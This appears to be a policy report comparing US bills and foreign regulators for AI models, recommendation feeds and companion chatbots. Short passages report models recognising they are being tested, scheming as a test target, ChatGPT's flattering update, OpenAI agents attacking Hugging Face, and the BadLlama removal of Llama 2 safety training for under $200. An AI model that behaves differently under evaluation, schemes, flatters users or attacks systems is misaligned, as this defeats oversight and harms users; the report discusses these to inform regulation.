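Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval works best when officials know what the product is and roughly what could go wrong. Unlike a drug in a trial, a general-purpose model has no target disease, set dose or agreed measure of success. Its makers and users also keep altering it, and some of its dangers could spread beyond the person using it. It could even do harm during development, before anyone applies for approval. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying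 drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, though better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could help.

Rare harm is difficult to detect even in a simple product. If a companion app seriously harms one teenager in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 will probably find nothing. A statistical rule of thumb is that when a trial of *n* people finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the developer would need to test about 30,000 teenagers and find no serious harm. Few drug trials are that large. A platform with a million users could enrol that many in a week, which makes a feed or chatbot easier to test than a drug, provided the platform gets consent and somebody follows the participants for long enough.

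That arithmetic doesn't work for a frontier model, because the danger comes from the one user in a million who is trying to build a weapon. Testers have to imitate that user by trying to defeat the safeguards, and if they fail, a more inventive attacker may still succeed. Models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told some testers that it thought they were testing it.

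The best reply is to ask the agency for a narrower judgement than whether a model is safe for everything, just as the FDA doesn't certify that a drug is safe for every illness. The agency could refuse models that fail particular tests, approve others for listed uses, and recall models when it finds problems the tests missed. For products that keep changing, the FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices get certain future changes approved in advance, as long as they stay within an agreed plan. A feed's owner could similarly get approval to adjust its ranking weights within limits, and apply again before giving predicted watch time more weight.

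### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and alter them. No agency can recall those copies, and the model's safeguards may not survive the changes. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. A reviewer who approved the original model would have learned little about the altered version.

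An agency could decide whether to approve an open model before the developer releases its weights. Under the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as reproduced by congress.wiki, releasing an open-source system already counts as deployment. But if the test has to assume that someone will remove every safeguard, few highly capable models would pass, and universities and small companies that rely on free models would suffer most. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should consider only the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines or closed models. That standard is fair for a model that explains textbook chemistry, but less reassuring for one that can find new weaknesses in software, which a search engine can't do.

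An American approval requirement would also not stop a Chinese company from posting its model's weights online. The agency could forbid American cloud companies from running an unapproved model, but it couldn't do much about people running copies on their own machines.

Dana's case is easier in this respect. The free model underneath her companion may have been acceptable for writing emails or practising French. The start-up made it dangerous by training it to prolong sessions and offering it to teenagers, so the licence should apply to the start-up's app. Most people her age get their apps from Apple's or Google's store, and an agency could require both companies to remove any companion app without a licence.

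## Proposals to add duties or offices to existing departments

Congress can also give the work to an existing department. Some of these bills cover software that makes decisions about people, ranks posts for children or serves as their companion. Others cover frontier models and would barely affect feeds and companion apps.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and reintroduced it most recently in 2025. It covers "critical decisions", which significantly affect whether someone can get a job, a loan, housing, schooling or medical care, and on what terms. A company that uses software for such decisions would have to assess the software's effects before and after putting it to use. The company would test the software's accuracy, compare results by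 characteristics such as race and sex, consult the people affected, and try to fix any serious harm it found.

The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary every year. The FTC would publish some of this information in a searchable register, so a rejected tenant could find out what kind of data a screening program uses. The bill would also give the FTC a Bureau of Technology and 75 more staff, a modest increase for an agency that has more than 1,000 employees but few engineers.

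The FTC would not approve anything, and it would mostly see what companies chose to put in their summaries. The bill gives the agency two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

Under the bill, a feed that shows a girl little but dieting posts isn't making a critical decision about her. The FTC could add new kinds of decision by rule if their effects were comparably serious, but extending a list that includes mortgages to cover video feeds would be a stretch, and since *Loper Bright* judges would have the final say on whether the law allows it. Dana's companion falls outside the list too, and her start-up was probably too small to be covered, since the bill applies mainly to companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue or data on more than a million people.

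### Rules from every enforcement agency

Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9125, the *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026*, on June 3, 2026. The bill would let any agency that enforces a federal law write rules about software that makes or influences decisions, if evidence shows that using the software is likely to "materially contribute" to violations of that law.

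H.R. 9125 would add the most to the powers of agencies that now have weak rulemaking authority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, could issue binding rules against software that discriminates by race or sex, which the main law it enforces doesn't allow. The FTC could make its rules under the bill through ordinary notice and comment instead of the slow Magnuson-Moss procedure, but it would have to publish an advance notice at least 60 days before proposing a rule.

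The bill could cover feeds, because it doesn't define "decision" and choosing the next video seems to be one. It is less clear whether a chatbot's reply would count. The bill makes the procedure faster, but the FTC would still have to link any rule to a law it already enforces. For example, a ban on ranking children's videos by watch time would have to satisfy the unfairness test, and the harm would be no easier to prove than it is now.

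The penalties also seem to have a gap, which the sponsors could fix in a sentence. Breaking one of these rules would count as breaking the underlying law, and a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act usually carries no fine. Breaking the FTC's Magnuson-Moss rules does carry fines, so the quicker kind of rule might deter companies less.

Under one provision, an agency that concludes that software is likely to contribute to violations but writes no rule would have to publish its reasons within two years. This would embarrass the agency more than compel it to act, and an agency could avoid the duty by never reaching that conclusion.

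### Bills on children, feeds and companions

Four bills would do more for the girl with the dieting posts, or for Dana, than anything above.

The Kids Off Social Media Act, from the Democrat Brian Schatz and the Republican Ted Cruz, would stop social media platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to anyone under 17. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. It is stricter than the California law that Judge Davila upheld, because parents couldn't consent to a personalised feed. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features, to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly American users would also have to publish a yearly report based on an outside audit. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 after the previous version died in the House.

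Neither of those bills would help Dana much, because both cover services where users post things for each other. Two other bills cover companion apps. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced after the parents' testimony, would ban minors from the apps. The Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. The CHAT Act, from the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, would let minors use the apps with a parent's consent and require the company to tell the parent if the child talked about suicide. The FTC would enforce it.

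The GUARD Act might have kept Dana off the app. Under the CHAT Act, her parents might have agreed to "a safe friend", but they would have heard about the self-harm months before the hospital did, if the software had recognised it. The GUARD Act protects minors with more certainty but is more open to challenge on free speech grounds, because it bars them from a whole kind of conversation.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Off Social Media Act in February 2025. None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026, and all will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

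### Testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's other bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would run classified tests and use red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would check for threats to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, models that help with weapons, and scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from its developer. The bill also lists erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which are much harder to test for in a laboratory. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

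A developer that refused to take part couldn't release the model, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if testing showed it was dangerous. Testing would still be useful, because little is known about what the standard should be. The Energy Department's only other means of influence is a plan for permanent oversight, which it would have to submit to Congress within 360 days and which could include options as drastic as nationalising work on superintelligence.

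### The June draft: a new center or the old one

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in the House of Representatives in June, would mainly impose duties on frontier developers and have a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department oversee them. It also covers other subjects, including teacher training and liquid cooling.

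CAISI already has that name, and press accounts treated the two as the same body. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) and the *Washington Examiner*'s *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* both reported that the draft would codify the office, giving the existing unit a basis in statute. The draft never mentions that unit. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary "shall establish" a center within 60 days and then appoint a director, and nothing in the section transfers CAISI's staff or its agreements with companies. The text therefore describes a new body, but Commerce would almost certainly turn its existing office into the new center, so "codify" is a fair description of the likely result, though not of the text. The wording was probably carried over from an older bill on the same office, to which DLA Piper's *Unpacking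 the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the passage.

Codifying the center would protect it from a secretary who wanted to close it, but only for three years, because the section then expires. During that time, the center could spend $100 million a year, collect fees, and pay experts far more than the usual federal salary.

The center would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check large developers. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the audits would take place twice a year and the auditors would be shielded from liability. The center would refer any violation found in an audit to the Attorney General. But another clause bars any government from regulating a company's activity with information the company gave the center. The clause covers organisations able to evaluate AI as well as those that develop it, so a developer could argue that it protects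 the audit reports too. Because the draft relies on audits for enforcement, it should state whether the clause applies to those reports.

The House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill on the office on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Substitute text from that week (House Science Committee, 2026) also uses "shall establish", but it puts the center inside NIST and replaces "Standards" in its name with "Security".

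### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions in the House as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill omits CAISI and gives most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

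The bill sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into groups by their revenue and their spending on AI over the past three years. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained such a model, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
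| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The company chooses and pays this organisation, which is the usual weakness of private auditing, but the bill counters it reasonably well by giving the organisation a reason to report problems. It loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the problem and the company failed to fix it.

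"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year. A popular model could easily produce more value than that, so it would pass. Many people would want a stricter standard for a disaster of that size, especially because the company gets much of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk.

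The Secretary of Commerce could also issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of such a risk. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. A company that defied an order could face penalties of $10 million a day. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that no other federal power could be used to restrict a model on these grounds. When Commerce used export controls against Anthropic in June, the company had none of these protections.

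The Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, models as dangerous as today's will gradually fall below the threshold, and the law will no longer cover them.

The bill's oddest feature is how little it provides for the office that would carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. It authorises no general budget or special hiring, and the fees cover only the cost of registration, yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. The Commerce Secretary alone would appoint this official, although the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The post is right that this looks unfinished, but a later draft could fix it without changing the rest of the bill.

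Supporters still saw progress in the July bill. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praising its narrower preemption and strong auditing. Roll Call (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years. The July bill would block new state duties only on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and would not affect laws that protect minors. However, the sponsors' summary includes no three-year limit and names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

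### The November proposals

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Instead, the bill went back for revision. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update includes an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and a power to issue corrective orders. Both address gaps, since in July the Under Secretary had no real office and Commerce could give developers only emergency orders.

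The same day, Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It has much in common with Trahan's bill, including safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency power over dangerous models. The big difference is that states could go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Without preemption, the companies will be less likely to support this version. The announcement doesn't name the department that would be in charge.

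### The bills compared

| Bill | Who oversees | What it covers | Approval before release | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | FTC | Software for critical decisions | No, but assessment first | FTC fines | Stays |
| H.R. 9125 | Every enforcement agency | Software that makes or shapes decisions | No | Those of the underlying law | Stays unless it conflicts |
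| Kids Off Social Media Act | FTC and states | Social media for under-17s | No | FTC fines | Stricter laws stay |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate) | FTC, with a smaller role for states | Platforms that minors use | No | FTC fines | Stricter laws stay |
| GUARD Act | Justice Department and states | Chatbots; bans companions for minors | No | Up to $100,000 per violation | Equally protective laws stay |
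| CHAT Act | FTC and states | Companion chatbots | No | FTC fines | Not a main feature |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Must take part, needn't pass | At least $1 million a day | Not addressed |
| June draft | Center in Commerce | Models above 10²⁶ operations | No | Up to $1 million a day | Development laws blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under Secretary of Commerce | Models above 10²⁶ operations | No | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overlapping frontier duties blocked |
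| SAFE AI Act outline | Not named in the announcement | Frontier models | Not announced | Civil penalties | Stricter laws stay |

None of the bills clearly requires an official to approve a product before release. Only the two social media bills certainly cover feeds, and only the GUARD and CHAT Acts certainly cover AI companions. H.R. 9125 might cover both if the FTC chose to use it.

The frontier bills don't cover these products, partly because of computing power and partly because of how catastrophe is defined. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot of any size harmed a thousand teenagers in separate conversations, the harm would probably not meet this definition.

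### The case for using existing departments

An existing department already has buildings, lawyers, a payroll and a place in the budget. Congress can give it a new duty without first settling which committee will oversee a new agency, and the department can start work with its current staff. The June draft's $100 million a year is a fifth of what Bennet's platform commission would eventually have received, though some of that saving may come from doing less. The July bill adds duties without funding them.

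The best argument for using existing departments is that they already have the expertise. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon, a tester must know how one works and have permission to discuss it. The Energy Department's laboratories employ such people, while a new agency would spend years recruiting them and obtaining clearances. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would draw on this expertise by having NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would be modelled on the levels used for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs.

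Nobody in government has comparable knowledge of feeds. The FTC knows the most, mainly from its investigations. An existing department could start regulating feeds sooner than a new agency could, but it would understand them little better.

### The case against

Dividing the work by type of harm suits software less well than it suits officials, because one fault can cause several types of harm. Flattery like that in ChatGPT's April 2025 update could encourage a teenager's delusions, an investor's bad bet and a patient's decision to stop taking medicine. Under these bills, it would concern the FTC, perhaps the Justice Department, and whichever agencies had written rules under H.R. 9125. Commerce, which would know the most about the model, would have no duty to act, because flattery isn't a critical safety incident. If Commerce received a report of something worse, the FRONTIER Act would restrict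 the report to people with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could ask to receive such reports, but the bill gives the FTC no similar right.

An office within a department also has little independence. *Slaughter* has narrowed the difference between such an office and a commission, since a president can now dismiss most commissioners too. But commissioners still vote in public and can publish their dissents, whereas an under secretary's superior can overrule a decision in private or leave the post empty.

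The last problem is that departments have other jobs. The Energy Department is using AI to speed up science under its Genesis Mission, with help from companies whose models it would test. Under the June draft, its center would "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI while licensing the people who check it. Commerce exists largely to help American businesses sell things, but it also decides which exports are too dangerous to allow. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including two companies that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Critics can fairly cite these approvals as a warning about giving Commerce the power to halt a frontier model. But a separate agency might not have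 refused either, because the administration as a whole decided to allow the sales, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

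## How well comparable regulators have worked

The European Union, Britain and China already have regulators for feeds, and the FDA has reviewed medical software for decades. Their records help test four common claims about a new American agency: that it could not keep pace with the technology, could not hire experts, would end up serving the companies it oversees, and would slow innovation.

| Regulator | Main powers over algorithms | Staff | Money | From law to first enforcement |
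|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Require risk assessments and audits, demand data, fine up to 6 percent of global revenue | About 138 full-time posts in 2025 | €46.1 million in 2025 | Just over three years to the first fine |
| Ofcom (Britain) | Require risk assessments and safer children's feeds, demand data, fine up to 10 percent of global revenue | About 350 on online safety in early 2024 | £169 million expected up to March 2025 | Almost two years to the first fine |
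| Cyberspace Administration of China | Require companies to file their algorithms, order changes, suspend services | Not public | Not public | About seven months to the first published filings |
| FDA (medical devices) | Refuse clearance, inspect, order recalls | More than 2,000, for all devices | Roughly $800 million a year, for all devices | 1976 law; first listed AI device in 1995 |

### Europe's cases against feeds

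The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year their owners must assess how their systems, including recommendation algorithms, might harm public health, children or elections. They must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an outside audit and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises 28 of these services and can make a company explain how its algorithm works.

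By early November 2026, the European Commission's log of its actions listed three fines: €120 million for X, and €200 million and €550 million for the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress. X was fined over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and the shopping sites were fined over illegal goods. None of the fines was for a feed's effect on users. Temu has since agreed to examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

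The Commission has challenged feeds through preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before any decision. In February 2026 it accused TikTok of addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* explains that the Commission judged TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. In July it made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook.

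On November 6 the Commission challenged how TikTok ranks videos. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them in a row. Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that the investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained TikTok's internal documents. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to recommend what users explicitly ask for, instead of inferring their interests from how long they watch.

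This is what happened to the girl whose feed filled with dieting posts. Commission officials believe no regulator had brought such a case before. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its exact test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. In the United States, such a rule would raise the unsettled question of whether ranking by engagement is speech.

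No published study shows whether the DSA has made feeds less harmful. In January 2026, the Commission told members of the European Parliament that the law had had a "significant impact" but that compliance was still unsatisfactory (Tar, 2026, *Digital rulebook wins flagged by EU Commission as pressure rises*).

The DSA covers chatbots only in part. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, but as a search engine. The extra duties that come with designation start four months after a company receives notice, and they would not apply to Dana's start-up because it is far too small.

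### Ofcom and children's feeds

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Ofcom, which also regulates broadcasting and telephones, enforces it. Under Ofcom's code for services that children use, in force since July 2025, companies with risky feeds must keep material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders out of children's recommendations. A company may use other methods if it can show that they meet its legal duties.

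Ofcom started with smaller services, most of them based abroad. By October 2026 it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Griffiths (2026), its online safety director, told a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act* that only two of the 11 had paid, a combined £135,000, or less than 2 percent of the total. Enforcement can still work when a fine goes unpaid, since some of these companies have blocked British users or started checking ages. A pornography provider introduced age checks before Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000 that September.

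Large feeds have proved harder to change. In March 2026 Ofcom gave six services until the end of April to explain how they would protect children better. Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* records that TikTok and YouTube committed to no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe. In July Ofcom began investigating how TikTok protects children (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*). In October it opened another investigation, into Meta's risk assessments.

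Ofcom also surveys children, so Britain has something closer to a measure of results. Personalised feeds accounted for 37 percent of children's exposure to harmful content before the new duties and 35 percent afterwards, according to Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short*. The duties may still have reduced exposure, because these figures are shares and would not change if children saw half as much harmful content from every source. The survey also has no comparison group of children without the law's protection.

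The clearest change in behaviour came after age checks began in July 2025. Pornhub's daily visits from Britain fell by almost half in the next two weeks, according to the web analytics company Similarweb. Some of the lost visitors probably switched to sites without checks or hid their location, so the drop overstates the effect.

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the web, generates pornography or lets users share its output with each other, but a private companion that does none of these things can fall outside it. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* reports that a law passed in April 2026 lets the government bring more generative AI services under the act. Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions that November. Until ministers use the new power, Dana's companion would probably be no better regulated in Britain than in the United States.

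### China's algorithm register

Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The company provides its name, the type of algorithm, where the algorithm is used and its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. In the filing system, it also answers questions about training data and the use of personal information. The regulator publishes only a short description of each algorithm. It released the first 30 entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

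Some of the rules would appeal to American reformers. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction, and delivery apps that assign orders by algorithm must protect their couriers. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules that would require a human to take over from an AI companion when a user threatens suicide. But companies must also promote "mainstream" values, and they must register an algorithm if it can sway public opinion, whether or not it harms anyone. The register therefore helps the government control what people read as well as protect them. Fines under the 2022 rules are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but companies that depend on the government's goodwill also risk losing it if they disobey.

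No public study has measured whether the register made Chinese users better off, but one has examined China's 2019 rule limiting children to 90 minutes of video games on most days. Zendle and colleagues analyzed about seven billion hours of playing time and reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2023) that they had found no credible evidence of a fall in heavy gaming. They couldn't tell children's accounts from adults', so they could have missed an effect on children alone. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the daily limits in Meta's settlement will work automatically.

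### The FDA and medical software

The FDA already has the power Tutt wanted to give an agency over dangerous algorithms, but only for medical products. Its public list of AI devices had about 1,250 entries by July 2025, roughly three-quarters of them in radiology. Nearly all reached the market through clearance, a lighter process than drug approval. To get a device cleared, the maker shows it is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A review typically takes four to six months.

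The FDA clears some faulty products. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, or about 6 percent. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices that their makers had not tested on patients. That suggests the FDA could catch more faults by asking for better evidence. But a recall can be as minor as a software fix, and a device that is never recalled may still be inaccurate.

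These figures also can't show how many bad products the FDA kept off the market, because it doesn't publish most of its refusals. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program the FDA had not reviewed, made by the software company Epic, to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the method. The case suggests that poor products can reach hospitals when nobody checks them first, and a regulator would have had good reason to ask for a test like this before sale.

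The FDA has much less experience with chatbots. When its advisers discussed AI for mental health in November 2025, it had not authorised any mental health device that used generative AI.

### Whether regulators can keep pace

Regulators have been slow in their most important cases. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok's feed in February 2024 and took 32 months to reach preliminary findings. It began investigating Grok in January 2026, while the chatbot was still editing photographs to undress people, but had listed no decision on Grok in its log by early November. In its *Communications Act 2003* report, the UK government expects additional duties on the largest services to start only in 2027, four years after the Online Safety Act passed.

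The Commission acted much faster on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It announced on April 22, 2024, that it intended to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself two days later. By August, TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024). The Commission had an emergency power and was targeting a single new feature. TikTok gave up little by agreeing, whereas changing its main feed would threaten its whole business.

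American courts have not been faster than European regulators, since the states' case over Instagram took about five years. Europe's delays are therefore a better argument for giving an agency emergency powers than for relying on lawsuits. Ofcom lacks such powers, and Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider granting them.

The FDA can review a product in months but takes years to change its own methods. It proposed advance approval of changes to AI devices in April 2019. Congress clearly authorised this in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance two years later. China's regulator moved far more quickly, publishing draft rules for generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. A softened version took effect in August 2023. But Chinese companies have little chance of overturning such rules in court, and no American agency could or should work that way.

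### Whether regulators can hire experts

Regulators have hired experts, but slowly. In Europe, the largest platforms pay a fee for their own supervision, so money was not the main obstacle. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records that the Commission added 80 people in 2025, later than planned, and spent €15.7 million less on supervision than it had forecast. Supervision occupied about 138 full-time posts, fewer than six for each of the 24 services then covered.

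Contract staff filled 92 of those posts. Each cost the Commission an average of €126,839 a year, including overheads, far less than a large technology company pays an experienced engineer. Ofcom recruited from Meta, Google and Microsoft, so some people will accept lower pay for this kind of work.

The Commission also has its own technical unit, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which has inspected and tested algorithms since 2023. Innovation Origins reported a planned team of 30. In 2025 the Commission paid ECAT €1 million from the supervision budget, a fifth of what it paid the EU's intellectual property office for advice. ECAT belongs to the Commission's research service, so it may have other funding.

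The TikTok case suggests that a regulator doesn't need as many engineers as the company it oversees. The investigators took two and a half years to build their tools, but one official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They could observe what the feed recommended and compare it with the company's documents. Judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon takes rarer skills, and this case is little evidence of whether a regulator could hire people who have them.

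An agency can also lose its experts much faster than it hired them. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed FDA device reviewers, including AI specialists, and within days asked some of them to return.

### Whether companies capture their regulators

The big platforms have an adversarial relationship with the Commission. By March 2026, the owners of Facebook, TikTok, Google, Amazon and other services had 11 cases in court over the supervision fees alone. The fines and accusations also count against the simplest version of capture, in which the regulator goes easy on the industry.

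Dependence on the companies is a more realistic danger. The companies choose and pay the auditors that the DSA requires. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that 79 percent of the auditors' opinions in the second year were positive and 6 percent were negative. KPMG, itself an audit firm, describes this as steady improvement. In its own investigation, however, the Commission preliminarily found on December 3, 2026, that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that this risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments. A company can apparently complete the paperwork every year without reducing the harm, as Woodrow Hartzog warned the Senate.

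The Commission has also protected companies' secrets too readily, which makes capture harder to detect. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found maladministration because the Commission had not properly examined X's risk assessment before refusing to release it, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

Bien and Prasad reported in *The BMJ* (2016) that 15 of 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA went on to work for or advise drug companies. This shows why a cooling-off period matters, though it doesn't prove that the reviewers approved weak drugs to get those jobs. The Bennet bill has no cooling-off period for its technical experts.

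Governments can put pressure on a regulator too. DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) considers geopolitics as one possible reason for the Commission's slow start. Later that year, weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, from entering the United States. An American agency would face pressure from its own country's president, who can dismiss its leaders.

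### Whether regulation slows innovation

No study has isolated the effect of the DSA or the Online Safety Act on innovation. The nearest good evidence concerns the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied Google's app store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have done little besides collect data, but the researchers concluded that users also lost apps they would have valued. The heaviest parts of the DSA should deter fewer start-ups because, unlike the privacy law, they don't apply to small developers.

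Approval before sale seems to delay products most when they are the first of their kind. Ariel Stern, an economist then at Harvard, found in a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices that the first product in a new category spent 34 percent longer in review than the next one, or about seven months. Reviewers had no earlier product to compare it with. Small companies, which are least able to wait, were less likely to be first in a new category. An agency that reviewed AI companions could shorten the delay by publishing its tests in advance.

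The growth of the FDA's AI list shows that companies will still develop products that need review, at least when they can point to a similar one already on sale. China's record supports a similar conclusion, since 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing process by the end of 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. Neither case shows how many products companies would have launched without the rules.
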